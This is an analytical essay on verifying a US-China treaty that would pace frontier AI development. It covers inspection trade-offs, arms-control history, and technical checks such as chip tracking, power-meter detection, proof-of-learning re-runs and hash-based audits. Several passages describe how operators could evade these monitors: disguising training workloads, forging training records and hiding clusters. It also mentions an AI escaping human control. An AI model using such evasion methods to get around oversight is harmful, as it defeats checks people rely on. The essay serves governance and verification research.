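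Some Americans who favour slower development want strict controls because they don't expect China to agree to a slowdown. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many supporters of tougher controls argue that the United States can risk slowing its own development only if something slows China as well. Controls could slow China without a treaty. But if Washington sees them as a substitute for Chinese consent, it will be unwilling to give them up in a negotiation, and Beijing will have good reason to see an American slowdown as part of a plan to keep China behind.

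The timing can't have helped, since the rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China could read it as a bargaining move, as a sign that Washington would keep tightening controls whatever the two leaders discussed, or as the result of a fight inside the US government. A threat works as leverage only if the other side knows what it must do to end it. The United States has so far asked for money in return for chips, but has not publicly offered to relax the controls in return for a slowdown.

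### Chips for safety

The simplest exchange would be access to American chips in return for Chinese safety measures. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, argued in May that the United States should reject "chips for safety" deals, and that a grand bargain to end the AI competition was neither realistic nor desirable. It preferred talks on the most extreme risks, which it thought both sides now took seriously. It cited as evidence the Shanghai AI Lab's tests for dangerous capabilities, whose results an Anthropic co-founder called similar to his own company's. Thorbecke also wants to keep safety talks separate from the economic contest, so that existential risks aren't used as leverage.

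If Beijing can get chips for taking a precaution, it may delay precautions it would otherwise have taken to protect itself, and hide how worried it is. Paying for measures that protect the country taking them, such as testing a model before release, may therefore do more harm than good.

A pacing agreement is different because it asks the lagging state to give up something it may want, the chance to catch up. Safety alone might be reason enough to agree if both governments were frightened enough. If they weren't, a leading state that refused to link the agreement to anything else could offer only the freeze that China is expected to refuse. Before the September dialogue, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggested a more modest link, in which the two countries would discuss pacing and share some AI research.

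What the leading state offers also affects whether the lagging state can rely on it.

| What the leading state provides | Whether it can take this back | Whether it helps the lagging state to resume racing |
|---|---|---|
| Money | It can stop future payments | Somewhat |
| Research knowledge | No | Yes |
| Chips | No, though they become outdated after some years | Yes |
| Rented computing power | Yes, immediately | Only until the leading state cuts it off |

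Rented computing power is the safest thing for the United States to offer, because an American company can switch it off as soon as a violation is discovered. For the same reason, China could not count on keeping it. Stafford and Trager mention a similar arrangement, in which the lagging state uses the leading state's AI without learning how it works. Like money, this arrangement would do nothing to stop the gap from growing. Knowledge and chips are more reassuring to China but riskier for the United States. A treaty could combine these offers, for example by starting with rented computing power and adding a fixed number of chips after each year of compliance.

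The two states could also agree on a ratio of compute. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives committee on competition with China, has proposed that the United States sell chips to China only while total American AI compute is at least ten times China's. AI Frontiers favours a ratio of around 8 or 9 to 1. Both are proposals for American policy meant to preserve an American lead, and China would be very unlikely to sign a treaty that made such a ratio permanent. But a treaty could set a ratio that fell in stages, so that the lagging state would narrow the gap each year it complied, while the leading state would keep an advantage for long enough to respond to cheating.

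Any ratio requires both states to know how many chips each has. AI Frontiers put the present American advantage at between 9 and 12 to 1, while Rhodium Group's estimates, which include the foreign computing power that Chinese companies can use, are closer to 6 or 7 to 1. The Trump administration estimated that the Chinese company Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Nobody knows exactly how many chips smugglers have brought into China. The two governments could argue for years over whose estimate to use, unless both allowed inspections of their factories and data centres.

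## Why states refuse the inspections that a treaty needs

Inspectors who enter a data centre to count its chips may also learn secrets that a rival can exploit, such as how the owner guards the centre, what it runs and how to disable it. A government that is complying with a treaty can therefore still have good reason to keep inspectors out. This conflict between proving compliance and protecting secrets is called the transparency–security trade-off.

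In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) build a theory of arms races around this trade-off. They try to explain why states so rarely give inspectors enough access to end the fear of secret cheating, which many people blame for arms races.

### Too little monitoring and too much

In their model, an inspecting state and an inspected state divide a benefit worth 1 in every period. Each period has the same steps:

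1. The inspecting state offers a split or takes a costly action against its rival, such as war, sabotage or an arms build-up of its own.
2. The inspected state opens itself to monitoring or stays closed, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to conflict.
3. If it accepts, it decides whether to work secretly on new weapons. A period's work costs k and succeeds with probability p.
4. Success becomes known immediately, because the newly armed state wants to bargain from strength. If the work has not yet succeeded, the inspecting state detects it with probability t, which is higher when the inspected state is open.

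A treaty has to meet two conditions. The first is that cheating must not pay. In simplified notation:

δ[p + t(1 − p)]S ≥ δp(N − V) − k

As in Powell's model, δ is the value of the next period relative to the present one. S is the two states' combined saving from avoiding an arms race, N is what the inspected state could secure once armed, and V is what it gets if the treaty collapses. The left-hand side is the largest reward for compliance that the inspected state could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right-hand side is the gain from cheating.

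The second condition is that the inspecting state must not learn so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the treaty:

1 + δW(t) + δ[pN + (1 − p)V] − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W(t) is what the inspecting state could get by attacking its rival using everything it has learned. The terms after W(t) are what the inspected state could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. A treaty has to give each state at least as much as its alternative, and the total to be divided between them is only 1/(1 − δ).

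The first condition sets a minimum for t and the second sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no treaty is possible.

Suppose δ is 0.9, so there is 10 to share. Without a treaty, an arms race leaves the inspecting state with 6 and the inspected state with 3, and wastes 1. A secret programme costs 0.2 a period, has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in each period, and would let the inspected state secure 8 if it succeeded. To make cheating unprofitable, the inspecting state needs about a 20 per cent chance of detecting it in each period. If its satellites and spies give it only a 10 per cent chance, it needs inspections.

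Now suppose inspections raise the chance to 40 per cent. If they also raise what the inspecting state could secure in a conflict from 6 to 6.5, the left-hand side of the second condition is 9.8, and a treaty is possible. If they raise that amount to 7, the left-hand side is 10.25, and no treaty can satisfy both states.

Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing useful in a conflict, some treaty would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. But they assume that a single period of secret work is unlikely to succeed. If the chance of success in the example were 50 per cent a period instead of 10, even certain detection wouldn't deter cheating. The same problem would arise if a training run could produce a decisive advantage before the other state reacted.

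In the model, a refusal is also poor evidence of cheating. Even without a treaty to violate, a state refuses inspection to protect its position in a conflict, although everyone knows it is arming.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office was also responsible for his security. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

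Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites like these. Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing whether giving way to the inspectors would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the war would not have happened. The first claim is plausible, but the second is less certain because the US government was already trying to remove Saddam and might have found another reason to invade. The United States also had some reason to be suspicious, since Iraq had hidden most of its biological weapons programme for years after the Gulf War.

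The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them. Limits on armies and air forces were harder to check, because a factory making airliners could soon switch to bombers. Inspections could have helped, and France and Britain both thought that supervision of Germany after the First World War had worked.

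Britain nevertheless refused to accept inspections of its own forces. The Admiralty admitted that some stocks of war material were dangerously low and that Britain was relying on other countries not knowing this. Ministers also worried that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about its defences in the Philippines. The powers made no agreement on land or air forces.

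During the Cold War, the United States usually asked for inspections and the Soviet Union usually refused them. According to a secret American paper from 1963, cited in the appendix to Coe and Vaynman's article, Moscow's main worry was military, because access to Soviet territory could give the United States more targets for a first strike. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, partly over inspections. By 1972 the two governments could count missile silos by satellite, so they limited silos and submarines, which were visible from above, but not the missiles themselves.

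The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles covered mobile launchers, which satellites could easily miss. The United States first proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. The final treaty allowed much narrower access, including permanent inspectors at one missile factory in each country. American inspectors used a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving the Soviet factory without revealing the design of permitted ones.

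The United States has also refused inspections that a rival's cheating seemed to justify. After it discovered the huge Soviet biological weapons programme, it turned down the chance to set up routine inspections of biodefence laboratories in the 1990s. Historians whom Coe and Vaynman cite say it did this mainly to protect its own biodefence work.

Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure does not show how much of the spending a treaty with safer inspections would have prevented. They also chose cases that varied widely, and did not examine every failed negotiation. The evidence shows that governments worried about the trade-off and acted on it, but not that it was usually the main obstacle.

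### Three inspections or seven

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Western governments wanted to inspect some of the suspicious sites.

The two sides had been arguing over the number of inspections for years. TIME's *world test ban chronology* records that in August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three and the United States wanted 20. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three a year, apparently believing that an American negotiator had said two to four might be enough. Kennedy (1963) replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that the negotiator had mentioned only eight to ten.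 Kennedy also offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying on the way to a site.

In February 1963 the United States lowered its demand to seven inspections, while the Soviet Union stayed at three. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote in *Letter from Macmillan to President Kennedy, March 16* that Khrushchev had been logical when he treated every inspection as espionage, but that having accepted three, he could hardly argue that four or seven would endanger Soviet security.

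The extra visits could have made a large difference to the inspecting side. Suppose instruments failed to identify 50 tremors a year, and five of them were secret tests. Inspectors who visited three of the sites at random would have a 28 per cent chance of catching at least one test, and seven visits would raise that to 55 per cent.

The two sides were deadlocked over procedure as well as the number of inspections. According to a joint letter from Kennedy and Macmillan, sent in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963), Khrushchev wanted to settle the number first and the details afterwards, while the Western leaders wanted to know how inspectors would work before they agreed on a number. The Western position made sense, because a visit to the wrong place, or one without enough freedom to look around, would reveal little. Kennedy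 and Macmillan also raised the idea of a quota covering several years. A newspaper report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, put the Western offer at 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year.

The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on how many on-site inspections to allow each year. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but left underground tests legal.

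### Who inspects whom

Rivals usually inspect each other. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, used a database at Uppsala University to examine 99 verification arrangements in 31 arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral agreements, 58 of the 61 arrangements, or 95 per cent, relied on the parties to inspect each other. In agreements between more than two states, 53 per cent did, and international bodies handled the rest.

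The sample is small, as the whole database holds 128 agreements, according to Uppsala's Alva Myrdal Centre (2026). One treaty can contain several arrangements, so the 61 bilateral arrangements do not represent 61 separate decisions. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) reports the same 95 per cent but counts 33 treaties instead of 31.

A rival's own inspectors have the most reason to look for other secrets. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral monitor could in principle avoid the trade-off by revealing only whether a state had complied. But each state would have to trust that the monitor was impartial and that the other side's spies hadn't penetrated it. That would be hard to promise after the CIA's activities in Iraq. According to the Uppsala figures, rivals have rarely used such a monitor, so there is little evidence of how well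 one would work between them. Proposals for an AI inspector are attempts to provide a neutral monitor.

### How AI compares with earlier technologies

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains why some technologies are harder to inspect than others. Almost all military technology has civilian uses, so Vaynman and Volpe ask how easily an outsider can distinguish the military uses from the civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need more access if the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets if the technology is deeply integrated.

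They applied these two tests to 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time, and studied 29 episodes in all.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses are easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles after 1970: limits that satellites could check | Warships, aircraft and artillery: limits checked by intelligence or restricted visits |
| Military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish | Nuclear materials: limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and spacecraft after 1970: almost no limits |

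Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right group the "dead zone". Between 1978 and 1989, Washington and Moscow held three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, and all three failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. Inspections might have settled doubts about what a spacecraft was for, but the United States feared that they would reveal too much about its other uses of space.

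Two changes probably helped bring about the 1972 missile limits, and their effects are hard to separate. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on the Soviet Union's shift to placing missiles in silos, which looked nothing like civilian launch pads.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone because military and civilian AI may differ only in their code, and both will be part of many other systems. They say that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". Their argument fits a ban on particular military uses well, but the historical evidence is thin, with only five technologies in the dead zone. They also excluded components such as microprocessors, so their data contains nothing very similar to the chips that an AI treaty would count.

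A pacing agreement could avoid the first difficulty by limiting every large training run, military or civilian, so that inspectors would not need to know what a model was for. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could similarly have banned all motor vehicles to prevent the secret production of military ones. Such a ban would have done enormous damage to their economies. A cap on new training runs would do much less damage, because people could keep using existing AI. Inspectors would still have to distinguish a banned training run from permitted work on the same chips.

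The second difficulty is harder to avoid. One data centre may serve banks, hospitals and intelligence agencies, so an inspection could expose information about all of them. Governments could require companies to do their largest training runs in separate buildings, which would make AI more like nuclear power. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accepted nuclear inspections because a reactor reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. But separate buildings would be expensive, and companies could no longer move work freely between sites.

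Under a limit on all large training runs, AI would therefore be closer to warships than to spacecraft. States have often limited such technologies, but mainly by relying on their own intelligence gathering or by restricting where inspectors could go. Military data centres would be the obvious places to put off limits. Coe and Vaynman note that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided thorough monitoring of civilian plants but none of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. An AI treaty that left out military data centres would have the same weakness, because a government that wanted to cheat would know to do it there.

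Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess. Other states could then respond only after the damage was done. That might be tolerable for a cyberattack, but much less so for an AI system that had escaped human control.

### What an AI inspection could expose

Nobody has measured how harmful each kind of leak would be. The table ranks six secrets by how much a rival could gain from them in a race or a conflict and how hard the damage would be to repair. A rank of 1 is the worst.

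| Secret | What a rival could do with it | Rank for the leading state | Rank for the lagging state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model without paying to train it | 1 | 6 |
| Security weaknesses | Steal weights or sabotage training | 2 | 1 |
| Algorithms | Get more out of its own chips | 3 | 5 |
| Military uses | Prepare for how the other side would fight | 4 | 3 |
| Location of targets | Plan sabotage or an attack | 5 | 2 |
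| Chip stocks | Judge how long the other side could keep racing | 6 | 4 |

The leading state has the most to fear from theft. A rival that stole its best model weights could wipe out much of its lead, and the state could never get them back. Its security weaknesses are the next most serious thing for a rival to learn, because they could be used to reach the weights, although the state can repair them once it knows about them. Algorithms may be the easiest to steal, because an inspector could remember a clever training method but not a trillion weights.

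A lagging state's models are worth less to a rival that already has better ones, but the lagging state has more reason to fear an attack, particularly if the leading state is considering sabotage to stay ahead. A count of its chips might also reveal how weak it is, much as inspections would have revealed Britain's empty stores. The lagging state would therefore probably find a chip count harder to accept than the leading state would, even though a count looks like the most modest request.

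These rankings depend on the circumstances. If the lagging state had almost caught up in secret, its weights and algorithms would be much more valuable. If satellites had already found all its large data centres, it would lose little by listing them.

### Better analysis and existing disclosure

The same visit could reveal more as AI improves. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a treaty that would require the United States and China to declare training runs above a certain size. Companies would keep tamper-evident records of chip use, and a joint body would compare them with chip inventories. Daley argues that better AI analysis would make cheating easier to detect but also let inspectors infer more about everything else. For instance, an analyst might work out from these records how efficient a company's methods are or when its next model will be ready.

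In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis raises both t and W(t). Better analysis could make a treaty easier if it let inspectors detect cheating with fewer records or visits. But an inspected state can't know what next year's AI will find in the records it hands over today. If the inspecting state retains copies, the risk keeps growing after the inspectors leave. Daley adds that if a government limits access to protect its secrets, opponents of the treaty in the other country can use the remaining uncertainty to demand more access.

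Inspections may also reveal little that rivals don't already know. AI companies sell access to their models, publish research and safety tests, and tell investors about new data centres. Some Chinese developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Baker (2023) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that states have accepted similar risks before. Nearly all disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Baker thinks the fears about AI could become equally manageable if engineers develop secure ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them.

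This argument is most convincing for locations and chip stocks, and less so for weights that a company has kept private, security weaknesses and military uses. Companies choose what to publish, and Coe and Vaynman assume that a state will already have revealed anything it would benefit from revealing. The remaining secrets are therefore likely to be the ones that would do the most harm if revealed.

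Public information also helps one government more than the other. During the Cold War, the United States believed that its open society put it at a disadvantage because the Soviet Union could learn so much without inspections. American journalists, courts and company reports now give China a similar advantage. The United States would probably need more access inside China than China would need inside the United States, and it would also have more valuable models to protect.

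## What can be checked in chips, data centres and records

Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would allow a training run of more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. Inspectors couldn't observe compliance directly, because they would have to establish that no such run had taken place anywhere in the country. They would have to break that claim into smaller ones and test each of them.

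### Turning a rule into claims

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate the computing that a state declares from the computing it might hide. Applied to the cap, their scheme gives inspectors four claims to test:

- The records of declared training runs are true.
- None of those runs used more than 10^26 operations.
- Chips at known sites did no other large-scale work.
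- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a scattered collection of chips, that could break the cap.

An operator can show that a declared run was small enough by giving a checker its records. Showing that there were no undeclared runs is much harder, because no single document or visit can prove it.

The treaty would also have to define a training run. A developer could use 6 × 10^25 operations to train a model, stop for a month, and use another 6 × 10^25 to improve the same weights. Each stage is below the cap, but the finished model has had 1.2 × 10^26 operations of training. To prevent this, the cap has to cover all the training that produced a set of weights, including the training of any earlier model the developer started from. It is less clear whether the cap should also cover the compute that other models used to write the training data.

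### Counting chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a simple first step in which inspectors visit each declared data centre, count the AI chips and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. Inspectors could start immediately if governments let them in.

Governments could also check roughly where a chip is without a visit, by timing its replies to signals from servers around the world. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of the server, since the signal has to travel there and back. But each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another machine answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think chips would need better protection against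 tampering before governments could rely on this method.

They recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, and a violator may not need a large building because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Tracking works less well for chips that already exist, because nobody outside China knows exactly how many it has. Even a treaty that tracked every new chip would begin with an uncertain count of old ones.

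### Accounting for what the chips did

Once inspectors know how many chips a site has, they can calculate how much computing it could have done and compare this with the operator's records. A site with 50,000 H200s has 36 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Suppose the records account for 34 million of them. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the other 2 million chip-hours could provide 2.9 × 10^24 operations, or 3.5 × 10^25 over a year at the same rate. Three such sites working together could just pass the cap in a year, though one alone could not.

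Cloud companies already keep some of the necessary records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that these companies use their billing and usage logs to report each customer's total compute to the US government twice a year. A customer could hide its total by splitting work between several companies, so the companies would have to share information. Two reports a year would also be too slow for this treaty, since a run that broke the cap could finish within 100 days.

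These records come from the operator, who may be lying. An inspecting state would want evidence from equipment the operator doesn't control, and an electricity meter is one of the simplest options.

During training, thousands of chips calculate together and pause about once a second to exchange results, so the whole building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Chips answering users' questions don't share such a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on a data centre's power supply and looked for this pattern. When the operator did not try to hide the training, five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96 per cent of training runs.

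The best disguise found was to vary the work in each cycle by extreme amounts. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute observations, but monitoring over a full day still caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, the operator also needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to get an equally good model. The false-alarm rate was 0.1 per cent for a day of observation, so a treaty that covered 1,000 sites would produce about one false alarm a day.

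Those results come from simulated data, and other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger the alarm. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of a real chip's electric current and taught a program to recognise permitted work. The program then flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time segments containing prohibited training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five different ways. But if an operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording the permitted work, the program may learn to treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise that recording closely.

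*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that classifiers identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in data from an ordinary computing centre. But in another test, which Kimpson and colleagues cite, accuracy fell from 98.2 per cent to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest cases when the operator disguised the work.

A meter is much worse at measuring how much computing took place. The same amount of electricity can power many low-energy operations or fewer high-energy ones, and the operator controls which kind the chips perform. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested Nvidia's older A100 chips and found that power readings alone might not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of a machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work can use less precise numbers, which the chip processes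 faster. When inspectors could also re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions, the figure fell to 5.9 per cent.

Even 5.9 per cent could be too much at a very large site. If the same figure held for H200s, a site with 100,000 of them could hide up to 1.9 × 10^26 operations in a year, almost twice the cap. A site with 10,000 could hide only a tenth as much. So total power use might be enough evidence for a medium-sized site, but the largest sites would need other checks as well.

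### Re-running a sample

Inspectors can check whether records are true by repeating some of the work they describe. In proof-of-learning, the developer regularly saves the model's weights during training, along with the data used between saves. An inspector picks two neighbouring saves, repeats the training between them and compares the result with the later save.

This check takes much less computing than repeating the whole run, but a cheat may be able to prepare for it. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that researchers have since found ways to make false records that pass the check and take less computing than honest training. Baker and colleagues list better detection of such forgeries as an open problem.

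Inspectors can sometimes catch an illegal run with a few hundred checks. A country with a million H200s could perform about 1.3 × 10^28 operations in a year, so a run of 10^26 would use 0.8 per cent of its computing. Suppose the operator disguises that run with false records, and inspectors re-run 380 equal pieces of the year's work, chosen at random. If they can recognise every false record they re-run, they have about a 95 per cent chance of catching the operator. For a country with ten million chips, they would need about 3,800 checks for the same chance, because the illegal run would be a smaller share of the total.

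Random checks can find false records but not work the operator never recorded, so inspectors also need a way to know that the records are complete.

Naci Cankaya's working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), combines both kinds of check. It relies on hashes, short codes that a computer calculates from a piece of data. A hash doesn't reveal the data, but if anyone changes the data, its hash changes too. The system works in five steps:

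1. Devices on the network cables calculate hashes of all the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips.
2. The inspecting state receives the hashes, while the operator keeps the data.
3. The inspecting state chooses some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator brings the matching data to a sealed room inside its own data centre, where computers confirm that it fits the hashes and repeat the work.
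5. The computers release only an agreed finding.

The operator can't replace the data afterwards, because the new data wouldn't match the hashes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for such a device, which would sit where a data centre connects to the outside world.

Cankaya designed the system mainly for checking how people use finished models. Training is harder to check because the chips exchange far more data with each other than with the outside world. Devices would have to record very fast internal connections or surround a much larger group of chips. Cankaya suggests starting with finished models and examining new models after training. Even so, the system could help enforce a training cap. If inspectors can show that chips spent nearly all their time answering users' questions, the chips had little time for secret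 training.

Repeating a calculation exactly is also difficult. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. Checkers need to know the type of chip, the software and how the operator divided the work. Cankaya has repeated a small model's work exactly and thinks this is practical for finished models. A reader of the draft eventually accepted this for finished models but not for training. The reader argued that one unpredictable component anywhere in the training software would spoil the comparison, and that forcing every company to remove such components would slow honest work too.

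Cryptographic proofs could eventually make re-running unnecessary, because they let an operator prove that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing private data. Cankaya cites a test in which one proof for a fairly small language model took 803 seconds on an A100 chip. That might be acceptable for random checks on finished models, but *OVIG* (2026) describes proofs for routine training of large models as still needing a lot of computation and hard to use at scale.

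### A data centre that both states verify

Some of these checks require an operator to give a machine that a rival helped build access to its weights, code and data. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes running such checks in a neutral data centre that both states would build, maintain and guard together.

Equipment in each ordinary data centre would produce hashes of its code, weights and data. Operators would later send the encrypted originals to the neutral centre, which would compare them with the hashes, test whether the work followed the rules and release only the results. Harack and colleagues describe two ways to make the hashes. One uses confidential computing, a feature of some current AI chips that lets them run an agreed program without revealing the data. The other uses new devices in the network. Both states would inspect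 the hardware and then monitor it continuously.

Cankaya's plan would keep secrets in the buildings where they already are, but every monitored data centre would need its own sealed room, and a leak from any of these rooms could be disastrous. A single neutral centre would be easier to guard closely, but both countries would have to send their most valuable secrets there, and a successful spy could steal from many companies at once.

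### Looking for undeclared sites

None of this equipment helps if the illegal run takes place somewhere the inspectors don't know about. Suppose a state hides 10,000 chips and runs them continuously at 40 per cent of their top speed. For H200s, the calculation for one year is:

10,000 chips × 10^15 operations a second × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds = 1.26 × 10^26 operations

The result depends heavily on which chips the state has.

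| Hidden cluster | Top speed of one chip (operations a second) | Output in one year (operations) | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 A100s | 3.12 × 10^14 | 3.9 × 10^25 | 2.5 years |
| 10,000 H200s | 10^15 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 H200s | 10^15 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 7.9 years |

A state with a million chips could break the cap in less than a year by hiding only 1 per cent of them. The count of chips would therefore have to be accurate to within 1 per cent, far better than today's public estimates of Chinese production. A stricter halt, like the one Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed for the United States and China, might require a lower cap. If the cap were 10^25 FLOP, a cluster of 1,000 H200s could break it in 9.5 months.

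Electricity use could reveal a hidden cluster. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, then 10,000 chips need 14 megawatts. A power company could notice that load but could not identify the user from it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably too low. Smelters, paper mills and large hospitals can also draw that much power day and night. A state could make the cluster even harder to detect by splitting it into 14 one-megawatt sites, though sending data between them might slow the training.

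National technical means, a state's own methods of gathering intelligence, are useful because they don't require the other state's permission. Satellites can photograph construction and detect heat, and intelligence agencies can look for network traffic typical of a large training run. Specialised sensors can help confirm what is happening at a suspicious site, even underground, but are less useful for searching a whole country. Harack and colleagues think such intelligence can make it harder for a rival to leave sites out of its declaration, but can't reliably reveal what the rival's chips are computing.

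People may reveal a hidden cluster that technical monitoring misses. Such a cluster needs engineers, builders and technicians, and any of them might tell an inspector. If 200 people know about it, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will. The 1 per cent figure is probably too high for a country where talking to foreign inspectors could lead to prison, as the long-hidden Soviet biological weapons programme suggests.

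### Comparing the main proposals

Baker and colleagues would combine six layers of evidence:

- security features built into AI chips;
- network taps, which intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure things such as power use;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- intelligence gathering by states.

They think each layer could be enough alone once fully developed, so a cheating state would have to defeat all six. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, together they would catch seven out of eight. In practice the layers wouldn't be completely independent. Cankaya notes that a state could secretly build copies of the inspection equipment and practise against them, and it would probably wait to cheat until it thought it could beat every layer.

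The table compares this plan with the other main proposals.

| Proposal | What it needs | How ready it is | Secrets it touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues: six layers | Secure chips, taps, sensors, trusted computers for analysis, and access to staff | The layers that rely on people could start soon; the technical layers need much more research | Depends on the layer; taps and chip features handle weights, data and code |
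| Scher and Thiergart: counting, accounting, re-running and limits on connections | Access to sites and, for re-running, a data centre that both sides trust | Inspections could start now; most other methods need years of work | Chip numbers and locations; also code and data when work is re-run |
| Harack and colleagues: added hardware and a neutral data centre | New equipment in all covered data centres and a jointly guarded centre | A few years, with serious effort | Weights, code and data, inside the neutral centre |
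| Cankaya: hashes, random checks and a sealed room | Network devices, guards and a sealed room at each site | A working draft with many open problems | Weights and users' data, inside the sealed room |

Baker and colleagues warn that the chip features and external devices can probably be defeated until engineers have tested and improved them. Scher and Thiergart think one type of secure add-on for existing chips could be ready in less than two years. Harack and colleagues say devices outside the chip might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install. New features inside chips would take several years, because companies would have to redesign the chips and then replace many of the old ones.

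Cankaya wants equipment that states could install within weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 per cent. Nobody has yet built the complete system. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is testing whether simple glass splitters can copy data at the speeds that AI data centres use.

One of Scher and Thiergart's suggestions suits a training cap especially well. Inspectors could leave fast connections within groups of, for example, 128 chips but severely limit the data passing in and out of each group. The chips could still serve users, because text answers need very little data. But the groups couldn't efficiently train a large model together, because they would have to exchange huge amounts of data. Scher and Thiergart expect this to need only small changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code, though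 inspectors would still have to visit and monitor the chips.

On 24 November 2026, researchers from China and other countries published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which groups the methods into three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. These roughly correspond to audits, re-running and network taps. The paper describes the approaches as complementary and of varying maturity, and calls for more research and testing before the two countries choose practical arrangements. It doesn't commit either government, but it gives officials a common starting point that didn't come from only one side.

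### What a limit on compute misses

Even a perfectly enforced cap would weaken as algorithms improved. If they halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, after three years a run of 10^26 operations would produce what had once required 8 × 10^26. The two states could lower the cap eightfold to 1.25 × 10^25, but each reduction would make the cap harder to enforce because a smaller hidden cluster could break it. At that level, 1,250 H200s could do so in 9.5 months.

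Researchers could keep finding these improvements through small experiments during the treaty, and the discoveries would make a later breakout faster. If the treaty banned some kinds of research, inspectors would have to know what small teams were working on as well as what the largest clusters were doing.

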